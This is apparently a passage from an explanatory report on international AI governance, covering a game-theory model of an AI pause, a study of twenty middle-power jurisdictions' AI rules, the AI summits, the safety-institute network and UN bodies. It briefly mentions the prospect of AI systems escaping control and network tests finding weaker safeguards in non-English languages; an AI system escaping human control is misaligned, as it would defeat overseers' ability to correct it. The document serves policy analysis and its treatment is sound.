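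Some of the assumptions favour a pause. In the model, pausing is perfectly safe and one country can still go on to win, whereas a real halt might last decades without solving the safety problem. The 15 percent risk is a judgement based on expert surveys with widely differing results. The model has only two players, who each choose once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause less likely. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence.

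Middle powers aren't players in this game, but they could change its values. Convincing evidence that AI systems escape control would raise leaders' estimate of C, and a believable promise to share the benefits would lower W. Roussel and colleagues think concern is already rising, and cite polls, the Bletchley summit and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The order is weak evidence, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

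### What have twenty middle-power jurisdictions enacted?

Schwab and colleagues collected 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills published by July 30, 2026, from twenty jurisdictions. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original texts, recorded where they found nothing, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction.

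Sixteen of the twenty cover at least three of the areas, but only the EU has binding, economy-wide AI rules in all four. Japan and Kenya also cover all four but have no binding rules. Chile and Nigeria have only proposals, and South Africa has nothing that qualifies, since it withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

Existing rules often lack something they need to work. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority. Prohibitions target how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so officials usually have to wait for someone to misuse it before acting. Of the 20 binding instruments, 15 never define general-purpose AI, which could leave a developer unsure whether they apply to its model.

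The study's categories come partly from EU law, so the EU was likely to score well. The study also leaves out military AI and covers only what the rules require, not whether anyone obeys them.

Leicht doubts that such rules can restrain frontier developers at all. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that foreign technology rules used to work partly because few politicians paid attention to them, and that Washington now treats control of its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI. The study doesn't measure whether any rule changed a developer's behaviour, so it can't rule out his view, but it found that most of these governments already regulate AI mainly where people use it.

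Middle powers could do more together than they do now. If twenty jurisdictions required the same test results before a model went on sale, a developer would need to prepare only one set, and would lose access to all twenty markets if it refused. Schwab and colleagues say governments can close many of the gaps in their own laws without waiting for a treaty.

### Have the summits and UN bodies achieved anything?

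The AI summits have achieved the most when a government or company followed up with money or staff. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and Britain set up its safety institute. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and governments agreed to form a network of national safety institutes.

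The later summits paid less attention to catastrophic risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, and the 2026 summit in Delhi set no binding limits. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) credits the earlier summits with progress on safety institutes and cooperation, but criticises the "glaring absence" of leadership from Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Delhi summit partly corrected this.

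The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2025, its members tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. These findings are useful to developers and to smaller countries that couldn't run such tests themselves. But the network has no power to require access to models. Its members rely on the access their own governments have, which the US government briefly put in doubt in September, even for Britain.

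The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the only binding international treaty on AI. It covers AI in general and adds no duties specific to general-purpose models, according to Schwab and colleagues. No African country took part in the negotiations.

The United Nations has the widest membership but the least authority over developers. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments, both limited to non-military AI. It appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel can assess the evidence in its reports but can't tell governments what to do. The first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, was open to every UN member, including the many that have no institute in the network, but it couldn't adopt binding rules.

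Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that serious global coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If that is right, the UN panel and the network could quickly become important after such a crisis, because the panel could establish what had happened and the network already has people who know how to test a model.
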